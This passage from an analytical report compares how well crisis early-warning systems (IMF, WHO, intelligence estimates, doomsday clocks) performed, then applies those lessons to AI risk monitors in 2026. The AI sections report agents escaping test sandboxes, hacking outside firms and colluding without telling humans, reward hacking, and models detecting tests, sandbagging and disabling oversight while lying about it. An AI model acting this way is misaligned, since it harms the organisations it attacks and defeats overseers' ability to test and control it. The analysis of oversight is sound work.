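| BIS annual reports, 2003–07 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| World Economic Forum on asset prices, 2007 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Economists' recession forecasts, 2007–08 | Late | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| WHO influenza alert, 2009 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
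| British risk assessment, 2017 | Already high | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Global Health Security Index, 2019 | First reading | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2019 | First reading | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| World Economic Forum on infectious disease, 2020 | No | – | – | – | – |
| WHO coronavirus emergency, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Late |
| COVID-19 expert surveys, 2020 | Late | Partly | No | Partly | Unclear |
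| WHO Ebola emergency, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Several of these scores are debatable, but most of the failures are clearly in the first and last columns. Seven of the 19 readings did not rise, or rose only after the trouble had started. Nearly every warning at least partly reached someone who could have used it. Yet only two have a plain "yes" for action: the KGB's alarm, which was false, and WHO's influenza alert, which many people later called an overreaction.

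The scores describe results, not the quality of the analysis. In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) warn against inferring good analysis from an accurate conclusion, because errors can cancel out and luck can play a part. The American estimates of 1984 may be an example.

### Explanations that one institution's record can test

The Doomsday Clock and the IMF differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show why either failed. Comparing warnings from the same institution is more informative because the staff, the rules and the state of the world are much the same for each, and several such comparisons are possible within the IMF.

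**Coverage of advanced economies.** The IMF's Vulnerability Exercise worked fairly well for emerging markets, but the Fund decided to add advanced economies only in October 2008, a month after Lehman Brothers failed, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Bilateral Surveillance in Selected IMF Member Countries* (2011). This gap also weakened the Fund's warnings to other countries. Its economists expected trouble to spread from emerging markets to rich countries, so they repeatedly pointed out Austrian banks' exposure to eastern Europe but did not consider a shock from the west. In Mexico, which had only small external deficits, the Fund's advice concentrated on long-term reforms. Mexico then lost exports, tourism, foreign investment and money sent home by workers abroad at the same time.

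A country's power doesn't reliably predict how frank the Fund was, though. One department covered Spain, Ireland and the United Kingdom, which all had property booms. Its economists gave Spain the strongest warnings and the United Kingdom the weakest, although Spain's economy was much bigger than Ireland's. Spain had just received a full financial assessment, while Ireland had received only an update. The economists praised a Spanish rule that made banks set aside more money in good years against future losses, but apparently never suggested it to the other two countries. The Fund mostly reassured tiny Iceland but raised sharper concerns with Switzerland, a major financial center, whose officials seemed to welcome them. How thoroughly staff examined a country and how they expected its officials to react may have mattered as much as its power.

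Coverage is not enough in any case. The Global Health Security Index included the United States and ranked it first.

Missing information explains much of why warnings failed in 1962 and 1983, when governments were hiding their plans from each other, but much less of why they failed in 2008. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that teams covering advanced economies typically received the data they asked for, and that thinner data in some emerging markets had not stopped the Fund from raising the alarm there. If a lack of data had been the obstacle, the Fund's warnings should have been weakest in those markets.

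Some of the secrecy came from the watchers themselves. In late 2006, IMF staff ran a highly secret simulation of a crisis, using the details of one of the most vulnerable countries. Foreign money later stopped flowing into that country much as they had imagined, and the country came to the Fund for a loan. The simulation anticipated the crisis well, but it couldn't warn the public because it was secret. Similarly, the National Security Archive has published a State Department document about a "sanitized" version of the 1984 estimate, from which every mention of Able Archer had been removed.

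The IMF's reports, the BIS's reports, the recession survey of February 2008 and the first estimate of 1984 all had calm headlines above worrying text. In their reply to the evaluation, IMF (2011), the IMF's staff said that their reports on Britain and the United States had cited many of the weaknesses but that they had "incorrectly judged their systemic importance". If so, those headlines reflected the staff's mistaken view rather than editors softening the message, and the staff would have had to change their minds before writing different ones.

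Hungary and Ukraine provide a small test of whether clearer headlines help. In 2007 the Fund's headline on Hungary became more optimistic. On Ukraine, its economists had warned for years about a credit boom, increasingly in foreign currencies, and had avoided reassuring language. Both countries were hit hard in 2008. Plain warnings did not visibly protect Ukraine, though two countries are too few to settle the question and the shock came from abroad.

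Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of warning systems whose levels trigger action with those whose levels do not. WHO's record is the nearest substitute. Its declaration of phase 6 in 2009 triggered vaccine purchases that some European governments had agreed to in advance. No comparable commitments depended on its emergency declaration of January 2020, and most governments waited.

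The comparison favors triggers, but the cases also differed in other ways. Manufacturers already knew how to make influenza vaccine, while in January 2020 there was no coronavirus vaccine to buy. A purchase is also easier to promise in advance than a lockdown. And a trigger passes on any fault in its underlying measure, such as phase 6's disregard of severity. The KGB's threshold of 40 might have led to much greater harm than wasted vaccine.

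Governments without a formal trigger for action often wait until the warning is unmistakable. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue that relying on such a warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. Waiting for certainty worked in Cuba in October 1962 because photographs of the missile sites arrived while the Soviets were still building them, but it failed in February 2020 because COVID-19 infections were multiplying while governments waited for better evidence.

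### Explanations that rest on separate stories

Other popular explanations have no such comparison behind them.

Infrequent readings can explain the Doomsday Clock's failure in 1962, but few of the others. The IMF published fourteen issues of its two main reports between April 2004 and April 2007, and their overall message stayed reassuring. The KGB's London office reported every two weeks, which gave it more chances to mistake something harmless for a sign of war. Frequent alarms can also damage a source's credibility. According to Ikani and colleagues, Western governments hesitated to believe Georgia's account of Russian intentions before the August 2008 war because Georgia had a reputation for raising false alarms.

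Dissenters had more access than people usually assume. John McCone and William Casey ran the CIA, and Raghuram Rajan was the IMF's chief economist. Reagan considered the signs of Soviet alarm reported by the CIA and other agencies, thought that "maybe they are scared of us," and wanted to discuss it with Soviet leaders face to face.

Nobody had to answer these dissenters. IMF staff told the evaluators that nobody faced consequences for an assessment that followed the prevailing view, even when it proved wrong. An economist could therefore ignore Rajan at no personal risk. A rule requiring the people who set a reading to publish their reply to a senior dissenter would take little effort, but the evidence for it is a handful of dissenters who turned out to be right. Nobody has counted the senior officials who dissented just as firmly and were wrong.

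Much of the disappointment with the Doomsday Clock and the Global Health Security Index arose because they don't measure what their readers want to know. The same mismatch explains the most dangerous misreading in the table, in which Soviet leaders seem to have treated a measure of long-run weakness as a sign of approaching attack. But the 1962 estimate addressed the question that mattered, whether missiles were coming, and got it wrong. WHO raised its emergency alarm about a danger already under way, and governments still delayed. Clearer labels would have prevented some misunderstandings but would not have improved the estimate or the response to the alarm.

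A broader explanation is that each failed reading depended on an untested assumption: that Moscow would see missiles as too risky, that selling loans spread the danger, or that the next pandemic would be influenza. This explanation is weak partly because it fits nearly every case, since anyone can find a false assumption behind a wrong answer afterwards. It is more than hindsight only where someone questioned the assumption at the time, as the IMF's own financial experts did in 2006.

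### Would better readings have changed decisions?

Much of the research on this question concerns wars and massacres. Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, kept hearing that leaders had ignored plentiful, high-quality warnings of disasters, and wondered whether the warnings had really been that good (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019). He investigated with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, and they published the results in the book *Warning about War*.

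Their chapter *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) reexamines the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the standard example of ignored warnings. Most of the sources that other researchers had cited as warnings contained only indications, such as reports of tension or violence, and gave a more ambiguous picture than those researchers claimed. Meyer and his co-authors think hindsight led people to overestimate the warnings and underestimate how hard the case was to interpret.

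Others disagree. Good Authority's *What did the Clinton administration know about Rwanda?* (2015), by a writer who lived in the country before the genocide, argues that there were ample warnings and that governments lacked the political will to respond. The two sides may partly mean different things by "warning". A resident can see that violence is coming while the cables that reach a foreign minister only describe incidents. The same distinction applies to the IMF's Stability Report. A remark that lenders are growing complacent is an indication, and it becomes a warning only when someone spells out what could happen, to whom and how badly.

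In the book's conclusion, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), they identify six factors that best explain whether a warning persuades:

- how hard the case is to diagnose
- how much the recipients have at stake politically in the country concerned
- the ability and credibility of the officials who give the warning
- whether a few highly credible outsiders take up the cause
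- how many other problems are competing for attention
- what policy the recipients already favor

Only the first is mainly about the evidence. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008) similarly points out that bias can affect how policymakers evaluate a warning as well as the analyst's judgment. A more accurate reading therefore removes only some of the obstacles.

Meyer (2020) applied the findings to COVID-19 in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*. He says the most effective warners have the personal trust of decision-makers, a good track record, an understanding of the leaders' agendas, a similar political outlook and a willingness to take professional risks. One of the most successful warnings in his research described how a foreign conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and an election, as well as the suffering it would cause.

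This advice is useful to a warner who is right, but of the five traits, only the track record has much to do with accuracy. A shared outlook can make a warner persuasive but uninformative. IMF economists had little to warn the Federal Reserve about partly because they shared its view of American finance. Intelligence scholars have long argued over the same dilemma. One camp, named after Sherman Kent, wants analysts to keep their distance from policymakers to stay objective, while another wants them close enough to be relevant. The cases here don't settle the argument, because Kent's independent office was wrong about Cuba and the IMF's deferential economists were wrong about the banks.

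Meyer also recommends telling leaders what they could do. He thinks a model from Imperial College London made such an impression on the British government in 2020 partly because it showed how death rates might develop under different policies. But a warner who proposes something politically unthinkable may lose credibility. According to a Reuters investigation that Meyer cites, British officials and advisers did not examine a lockdown in depth early on because they considered it inconceivable.

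Latvia is the best available test of whether a good warning is enough. The Fund grew more alarmed in its reports on the country from 2004 onward. Wages doubled in three years, and the external deficit passed 20% of annual output. The Fund's economists identified the weaknesses in the banks, told the government years ahead and drew on the experience of other countries. The economy still shrank by 18% in 2009, one of the worst contractions in the world. The evaluators blame the dispute over the exchange rate, but the warnings were already three years old by then. Some officials in emerging markets said the Fund was stressing weaknesses that everyone already knew about.

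Inaction isn't always a failure, however. Under Ikani and colleagues' criteria, decision-makers must give a good warning due attention, keep an open mind and accept the analysis unless they have sound reasons to doubt it. They don't have to act, because a government may have no realistic option or may face a more urgent problem. By that standard, the last column of the table is too harsh on some governments. It is probably fair to those that waited through February 2020, when testing and stockpiling were possible and cost little compared with the danger.

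Better readings would probably have made the most difference where a few officials could easily take a useful step, as with the flights over Cuba in 1962 or the conduct of Able Archer in 1983. Restraining a popular housing boom needs agreement from many more people, most of whom are making money from it. An easy step can also be too small, or replace a real response. *Warnings*, a book reviewed by NDU Press (2017), cautions against answering a potential catastrophe with further study.

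### How the choice of crises affects the verdict

Most of these crises are famous partly because they surprised people. Experts look worse than they are as a result, because crises that everyone saw coming seldom lead to an inquiry into who failed to warn. Inquiries also depend on memory. Ikani and colleagues point out that analysts may unconsciously play down how surprised they were, because surprise implies professional failure, while politicians may exaggerate their surprise to excuse doing nothing.

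The choice of barometers has the opposite effect, because people remember the ones that were right. Lamdany and Wagner record that the advisory group that commented on the IMF evaluation included William White. He was a sensible choice, but nobody running an inquiry seeks out the economists who predicted a crash in 2007 for reasons that turned out to be irrelevant.

Luck could account for some of the successes. If each of the 19 readings had a 10% chance of looking right by accident, about two would. A warning that named the right mechanism is less likely to have been lucky, but only if it listed few others. The BIS named four dangers in 2007. If ten were plausible, someone choosing four at random would have had a 40% chance of including the right one. BIS economists also explained how careless lending could lead to losses at the banks, which is better evidence of skill because a random guess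 would not have supplied that explanation.

Prevented crises also drop out of the record, so a barometer looks less accurate the more often governments act successfully on its warnings. Suppose 100 crises are developing, a barometer warns of 80, and governments prevent half of those 80. Sixty crises then occur, 40 of them after a warning, so the barometer seems to have anticipated 67% of crises when it really anticipated 80%. If governments instead prevent 90% of the crises they are warned about, only 28 occur, 8 of them after a warning, and the same barometer seems to have anticipated 29%.

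Successful prevention can't explain the poor record of most barometers in the table, because governments rarely acted on them. It may matter more for small conflicts and outbreaks, which are easier to prevent. Meyer cites Macedonia in 2001, where outside governments remembered the lessons of the recent war in neighboring Kosovo and acted to prevent ethnic conflict. Nobody can say how bad a war they avoided, so whoever warned them can't be credited with averting a crisis of known size.

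## AI risk monitoring: the bodies, their record so far and the lessons that apply

Several bodies now monitor the danger from advanced AI, and events in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of their readings. In June an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and using the internet. The Australian government did not find out about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

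In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that agents from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other firms. These incidents were small, non-catastrophic examples of AI acting outside its makers' control, which several of the monitors exist to warn about.

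### The monitors and their powers

The newest clock is the AI Safety Clock, which IMD, a Swiss business school, launched in September 2024 in imitation of the Doomsday Clock (IMD, 2024). Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that acts without human oversight, could inflict significant harm on humanity.

Two international groups of scientists publish assessments of AI. Governments asked for the first group's report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations. The second group, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026.

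Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert", with its reasons, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand information and evaluate the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

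The remaining monitors test the models themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute often tests them before release. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, much the same access as its own employees have. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups a month later.

| Monitor | What it assesses | How often | What it can do |
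|---|---|---|---|
| IMD's AI Safety Clock | Nearness of uncontrolled AI | Irregularly, five settings in 18 months | Publish |
| Doomsday Clock | All man-made threats, AI among them | Usually each January | Publish |
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | Yearly, with occasional updates | Publish, without recommending policies |
| UN scientific panel | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI | Yearly, with briefs on urgent topics | Inform a UN dialogue between governments |
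| EU scientific panel | Risks from particular models | When it sees cause | Alert a regulator that can investigate and fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Abilities and behavior of leading models | Continuously | Test models that companies share |
| Evaluators inside companies | Models and safety practices at one company | Continuously | Publish, subject to redactions |

### IMD's clock

IMD has moved its clock four times, always toward midnight. IMD (2025) lists the first four settings, and IMD (2026) announced the fifth. The last column is the average speed since the previous setting:

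| Date | Minutes to midnight | Change | Minutes per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2024 | 29 | – | – |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | 24 | 2 | 1.0 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 4 | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 | 0.3 |

In September 2025 IMD moved its clock four minutes, called the move its largest yet and wrote of an "accelerating pace of risk escalation". But almost seven months had passed since the previous setting, so the clock had slowed down. By March 2026 it was moving at about a third of its original speed. IMD did not present the slowdown as good news, and probably did not intend it as a finding. But if the clock's speed does not show how fast risk is growing, it is hard to see what a minute measures.

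On the page for its *AI Safety Clock*, IMD says it combines expert opinion with information from over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, but it doesn't explain how it turns these into a number of minutes. IMD calls most predictions about such AI "speculative opinions" and its own approach more rigorous, but it also says it isn't making predictions, and compares doing so to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket.

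The stated reasons for moving the clock also overlap. In September 2025 IMD wrote that AI agents had crossed "from experimentation to mainstream deployment". In March 2026 it used almost the same words to describe the defining shift of the six months since September, so it may have moved the clock twice for one development. The March statement also covers chip deals, sales of humanoid robots and job cuts at a payments company, which have little to do with losing control of AI.

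IMD did show foresight on one point. It wrote that the clock's next move would depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed thresholds such as fully autonomous agents operating continuously across organizations with little oversight, or models planning long-term or AI systems coordinating with each other.

Something like this coordination happened four months later. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, describes how a model under test at OpenAI broke out to find the answers and hacked into another company's servers. Hundreds of agents colluded, and none tried to notify a human. Yet IMD's page still lists March's 18 minutes as the latest assessment. IMD had named a sign to watch for, which the keepers of the Doomsday Clock had not done before 1962, but the benefit is lost if IMD doesn't move its clock when the sign appears.

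### What the other monitors said before the summer

AI was among the reasons for the Doomsday Clock's move in January 2026, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). In its detailed statement on technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists worried about false answers from AI systems, disinformation, the possible use of AI to design new pathogens, and the military's growing reliance on AI, especially in decisions about nuclear weapons. These are all cases of people misusing AI or trusting it too much, and the statement did not discuss AI agents that break out of a test.

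The Clock has not moved since January, and the website still showed 85 seconds alongside the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue. In September the physicist Daniel Holz, who belongs to the Bulletin, called AI an "extremely urgent threat", according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* by the Chinese technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026). Holz may have thought that the January setting already reflected this threat, but nobody can tell because the Clock combines AI with nuclear war and climate change.

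The International AI Safety Report came closer. Bengio and colleagues listed several ways in which testing was becoming less reliable:

- Models increasingly distinguished tests from real use.
- They also found loopholes that earned a high score without doing the intended task, which researchers call "reward hacking".
- In laboratory experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

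A model hacking another company to find the answers to its test is an extreme case of reward hacking, a mechanism the report had named five months earlier.

But Bengio and colleagues also wrote that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" and that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. The first statement depends on a narrow definition of "loss of control", which covers only cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The summer's incidents don't qualify, but a minister who read only that statement would still have been surprised in July. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that models typically failed in basic ways or were caught when they showed such behaviors. According to Tang, OpenAI admitted in its own account of the Hugging Face attack that similar cheating had happened before and came to light this time only because an outside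 company suffered harm.

The UN panel's central warning, published on 1 July, was that current safeguards "cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The Medicare breach had already happened, but the panel could not have taken it into account because even the Australian government didn't know about it yet. This was the panel's first report, so, like the pandemic warning of September 2019, it can't show that the danger has risen. The panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was one of the two people who signed the introductory message to the panel's report.

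### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of how fast AI would improve are easier to score than statements about danger. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

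Bengio and colleagues had published forecasts for the same benchmark. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave models a 50% chance of solving 55% of the benchmark's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and a 50% chance of solving 75% by 2030. Half of all results should exceed the median forecast, so a result that does is not necessarily evidence of an error. But if the two sets of problems are comparable, models seem to have reached the median forecast for 2030 about four years early.

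The pace of agents' progress was another surprise. METR measures it with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that a similar measure, with a stricter 80% success rate, was doubling every seven months. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

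The COVID-19 experts who forecast weekly cases in early 2020 made a similar mistake. When something doubles every few months, a forecaster who expects steady gains quickly falls behind. Todd's result also matters for other risks. Superforecasters gave a much lower probability of nuclear catastrophe than nuclear experts did, and some readers trust them more because of their record. Despite that record, they were further off than the specialists on AI. But the AI forecasts all concern one boom, so their misses count as roughly one large error, and the same forecasters could look right if progress slows.

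Underestimating progress also does not necessarily mean underestimating danger, since someone could have predicted the 94% exactly without knowing whether agents would attack Hugging Face.

### How quickly a reading goes out of date

The rate of progress determines how long a reading stays useful:

Growth between readings = 2^(months between readings ÷ doubling time in months)

| Time between readings | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | What a 27-hour horizon becomes at the faster rate |
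|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 272 hours |

At the rate METR reported in November 2026, time horizons grow about tenfold between annual reports and threefold between half-yearly ones. A tenfold increase from 27 hours to 272 would take them from tasks of three or four working days to tasks of almost seven working weeks. At the slower rate most experts had in mind until recently, an annual report would become about as outdated as a half-yearly report does now.

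The evidence in the second International AI Safety Report is also older than the publication date suggests, because the report covers research published before December 2025. If the third report appears in February 2027, the second's evidence will be about 14 months old by then, and horizons could have grown fifteenfold in that time. The report's organizers seem to have recognized the problem, since they issued two short updates in late 2025. The UN panel also plans briefs on fast-moving topics, although its next annual report is not due until May 2027.

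A tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times the danger. Frequent readings also do not correct a wrong assumption, as the IMF showed by issuing fourteen reassuring reports before the financial crisis. A sensible compromise would be to publish a short reading whenever a key measure has doubled since the last one, which would currently mean three or four a year, and fewer if progress slowed.

### Coverage and access

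Before 2008 the IMF's internal ratings of countries' vulnerability left out rich countries, where the crisis began. AI monitors have a similar gap. The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were running in internal environments, so anyone who examined only products on sale would have missed them. Even the EU's powers may not cover these tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion applies here, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

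Monitoring can leave out countries as well as models. According to a daily news digest, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026), twenty countries and the EU asked the UN in September for an AI watchdog able to verify compliance. The United States and China, which have the leading developers, were not among them. A watchdog without those two countries would resemble a financial assessment program that the United States was free to decline.

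The British institute has better access to AI models than most governments, but others can take that access away. Washington had asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute and dropped the request in October, according to a Reuters report cited in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026). Any company that followed the request would have withheld its new models even if it was willing to cooperate with the institute.

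Evaluators inside the companies come closest to filling the gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised them on 12 September, and IBTimes UK's *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing* (2026) reported a matching pledge from OpenAI's Sam Altman the next day. The terms differ in ways that matter:

- Under *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.
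- Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI's four assessors publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A delay is serious because, at the current rate, time horizons grow by almost 80% in three months. Both arrangements are also voluntary, and Tang argues that pledges by individual companies cannot replace international cooperation.

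Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently inside banks. That precedent is not very reassuring, since American regulators had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. People who work alongside a company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions, as IMF economists came to share the Federal Reserve's. METR now works inside both companies, which will help it compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect its findings on both.

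The AI record so far supports the lesson about coverage more than any other lesson from earlier crises, because the known incidents happened where outsiders had the least access. It is unknown whether embedded evaluators would have caught these incidents, because the evaluators arrived afterwards.

### Levels that trigger action

WHO's 2009 influenza alert led to action because governments had signed contracts that depended on it. AI has a rough equivalent in the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025, which describe what the companies will do as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year without waiting for proof of danger, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

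However, companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. IMD reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a more flexible roadmap of non-binding commitments.

The American government has acted without publishing its levels. At its request, OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Both cases, described in *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), show that a government can hold back a model quickly. But in August the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating advanced AI, as Hiscott and colleagues reported in a later newsletter. Secrecy may keep developers from preparing a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from counting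 the hits and false alarms, as with the IMF's private briefings to ministers.

An EU alert is issued under public law and backed by penalties, but the Commission can choose whether to respond. An alert could therefore be formally correct and still be followed by weeks of waiting, as WHO's emergency declaration was in January 2020.

Deciding where to set the levels is harder. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to tell when a model is likely enough to undermine human control that mandatory measures are justified, partly because several abilities might combine in ways nobody understands. The influenza scale had a similar fault, since it measured spread when severity mattered. A trigger based only on time horizons would be easy to operate but might well repeat that mistake.

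### Probabilities, dissent and the cost of being wrong

The International AI Safety Report says that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. It does not say how many hold each view or what probability they assign. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) prepared the report's four scenarios for 2030, which range from a halt in progress to AI that matches humans at most mental work. The report describes all four as plausible without giving probabilities, and a range this broad is almost certain to include what happens.

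The mathematics forecasts in the same report proved inaccurate, which made them more useful, because readers could see within months that progress was faster than expected. Similar questions about danger are not hard to write. The report might have asked in February how likely an AI agent was to break into an outside organization's systems by the end of August. Experts would have had the answer within half a year, and the monitors would now have the start of a track record.

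Individual researchers do give figures for the worst outcome. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tang. As with nuclear war, a few years without a catastrophe would be little evidence for or against that figure.

Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes this as part of growing alarm inside the industry. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of development.

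AI researchers are in a very different position from IMF staff, who feared that strong dissent would ruin their careers. They have been able to make their warnings heard, though Coxon did so only after leaving, and California has protected some of them by law since January 2026. At Anthropic, alarm is hardly a dissenting view, since the chief executive shares it. Staff who think the danger is exaggerated may need more protection there. People who fear powerful AI may also be more likely to join a company founded to make it safe, so widespread fear among its staff is weaker evidence of danger than it appears. Requiring monitors to publish objections from senior figures, with a reply, would help both those who raise the alarm and those who think it exaggerated.

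The remaining lesson comes from the war scare of 1983. A presidential board later wanted analysts to state how probable each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly dismissing it. Altman has addressed the opposite error, too much caution, telling Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI (quoted in Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). That principle is reasonable, because keeping a useful technology from people also does harm, but it gives little guidance without an estimate of how bad those things would be.

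An invented example shows why. Suppose that holding back a model for a month of testing costs $1 billion in lost benefits, and that testing would prevent a fifth of the expected damage from a large cyberattack. If the attack would cost $50 billion, the delay is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds 10% (1 ÷ (0.2 × 50)). If it would cost $500 billion, the delay is worthwhile above 1%. Two officials could agree that the probability is 3% and still reach opposite decisions because one was thinking of the $50 billion attack and the other of the $500 billion one. A barometer that reports only the probability of an attack would not reveal that disagreement.

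The method works better for moderate disasters than for human extinction, because extinction would be bad enough to justify almost any precaution. The summer's incidents suggest that moderate disasters will come first.

### Where the comparison with earlier crises fails

*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), by a former Irish president and a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious disease, and must now do so with AI. The precedent is encouraging for institutions but less helpful for measuring risk.

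Unlike viruses, AI models may behave differently when they notice that they are being studied. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily lead a model to change its behavior, but there are signs that some models do. OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report carried by AIAIAI.FYI's news aggregator, *AI safety*.

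In the worst case, the effect on a barometer would be severe. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but never when it suspects a test:

- If it never suspects a test, 1,000 test runs will produce about 10 cases of misbehavior. The chance of seeing none is about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).
- If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 40 of the 1,000 are informative. The chance of seeing no misbehavior is then about 67% (0.99⁴⁰).

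The evaluators would more likely than not report no problems. Nobody knows how close real models are to this worst case. A model that also suspected tests during ordinary work would behave well during that work too.

This problem isn't entirely new, since the Soviet Union hid its missiles from American analysts in 1962, but it creates a conflict between two of the lessons. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Tying a threshold more firmly to action increases the incentive for a model, or its developer, to stay below it. Evaluators can reduce the risk by observing real use as well as tests, which is another reason to place them inside the companies.

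Bodies that monitor AI also have no past catastrophe to calibrate against. IMF staff could derive danger thresholds from dozens of currency crises, and even the KGB had the Second World War, though it was a poor guide. AI monitors do have incidents to learn from. If companies reported all of them in the same way, researchers could learn how often agents exceed their instructions and whether the rate is rising. For now, the count depends heavily on which companies report. A company that reports many incidents may be looking harder for them, just as countries with better testing reported more COVID-19 deaths.

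Finally, an alarming reading can make the danger worse, as the KGB's index may have done in 1983. A measure of AI capability could have a similar effect, because it also shows who is ahead, and a government that learns it is behind may speed up. Rivalry already seems to affect how AI warnings are received. When Amodei published an essay that called for a slowdown and also urged Washington to impede China, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", according to a Guardian report cited by Linford (2026) in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook*. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

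Nobody has shown that any published index has sped up the AI race, and companies had plenty of reasons to hurry before IMD built its clock. The worry that an index could do so is a better reason to choose its publisher carefully than to publish none. Beijing can more easily dismiss a warning from an American company than one from a UN panel with members from every region.

### Is a single index useful?

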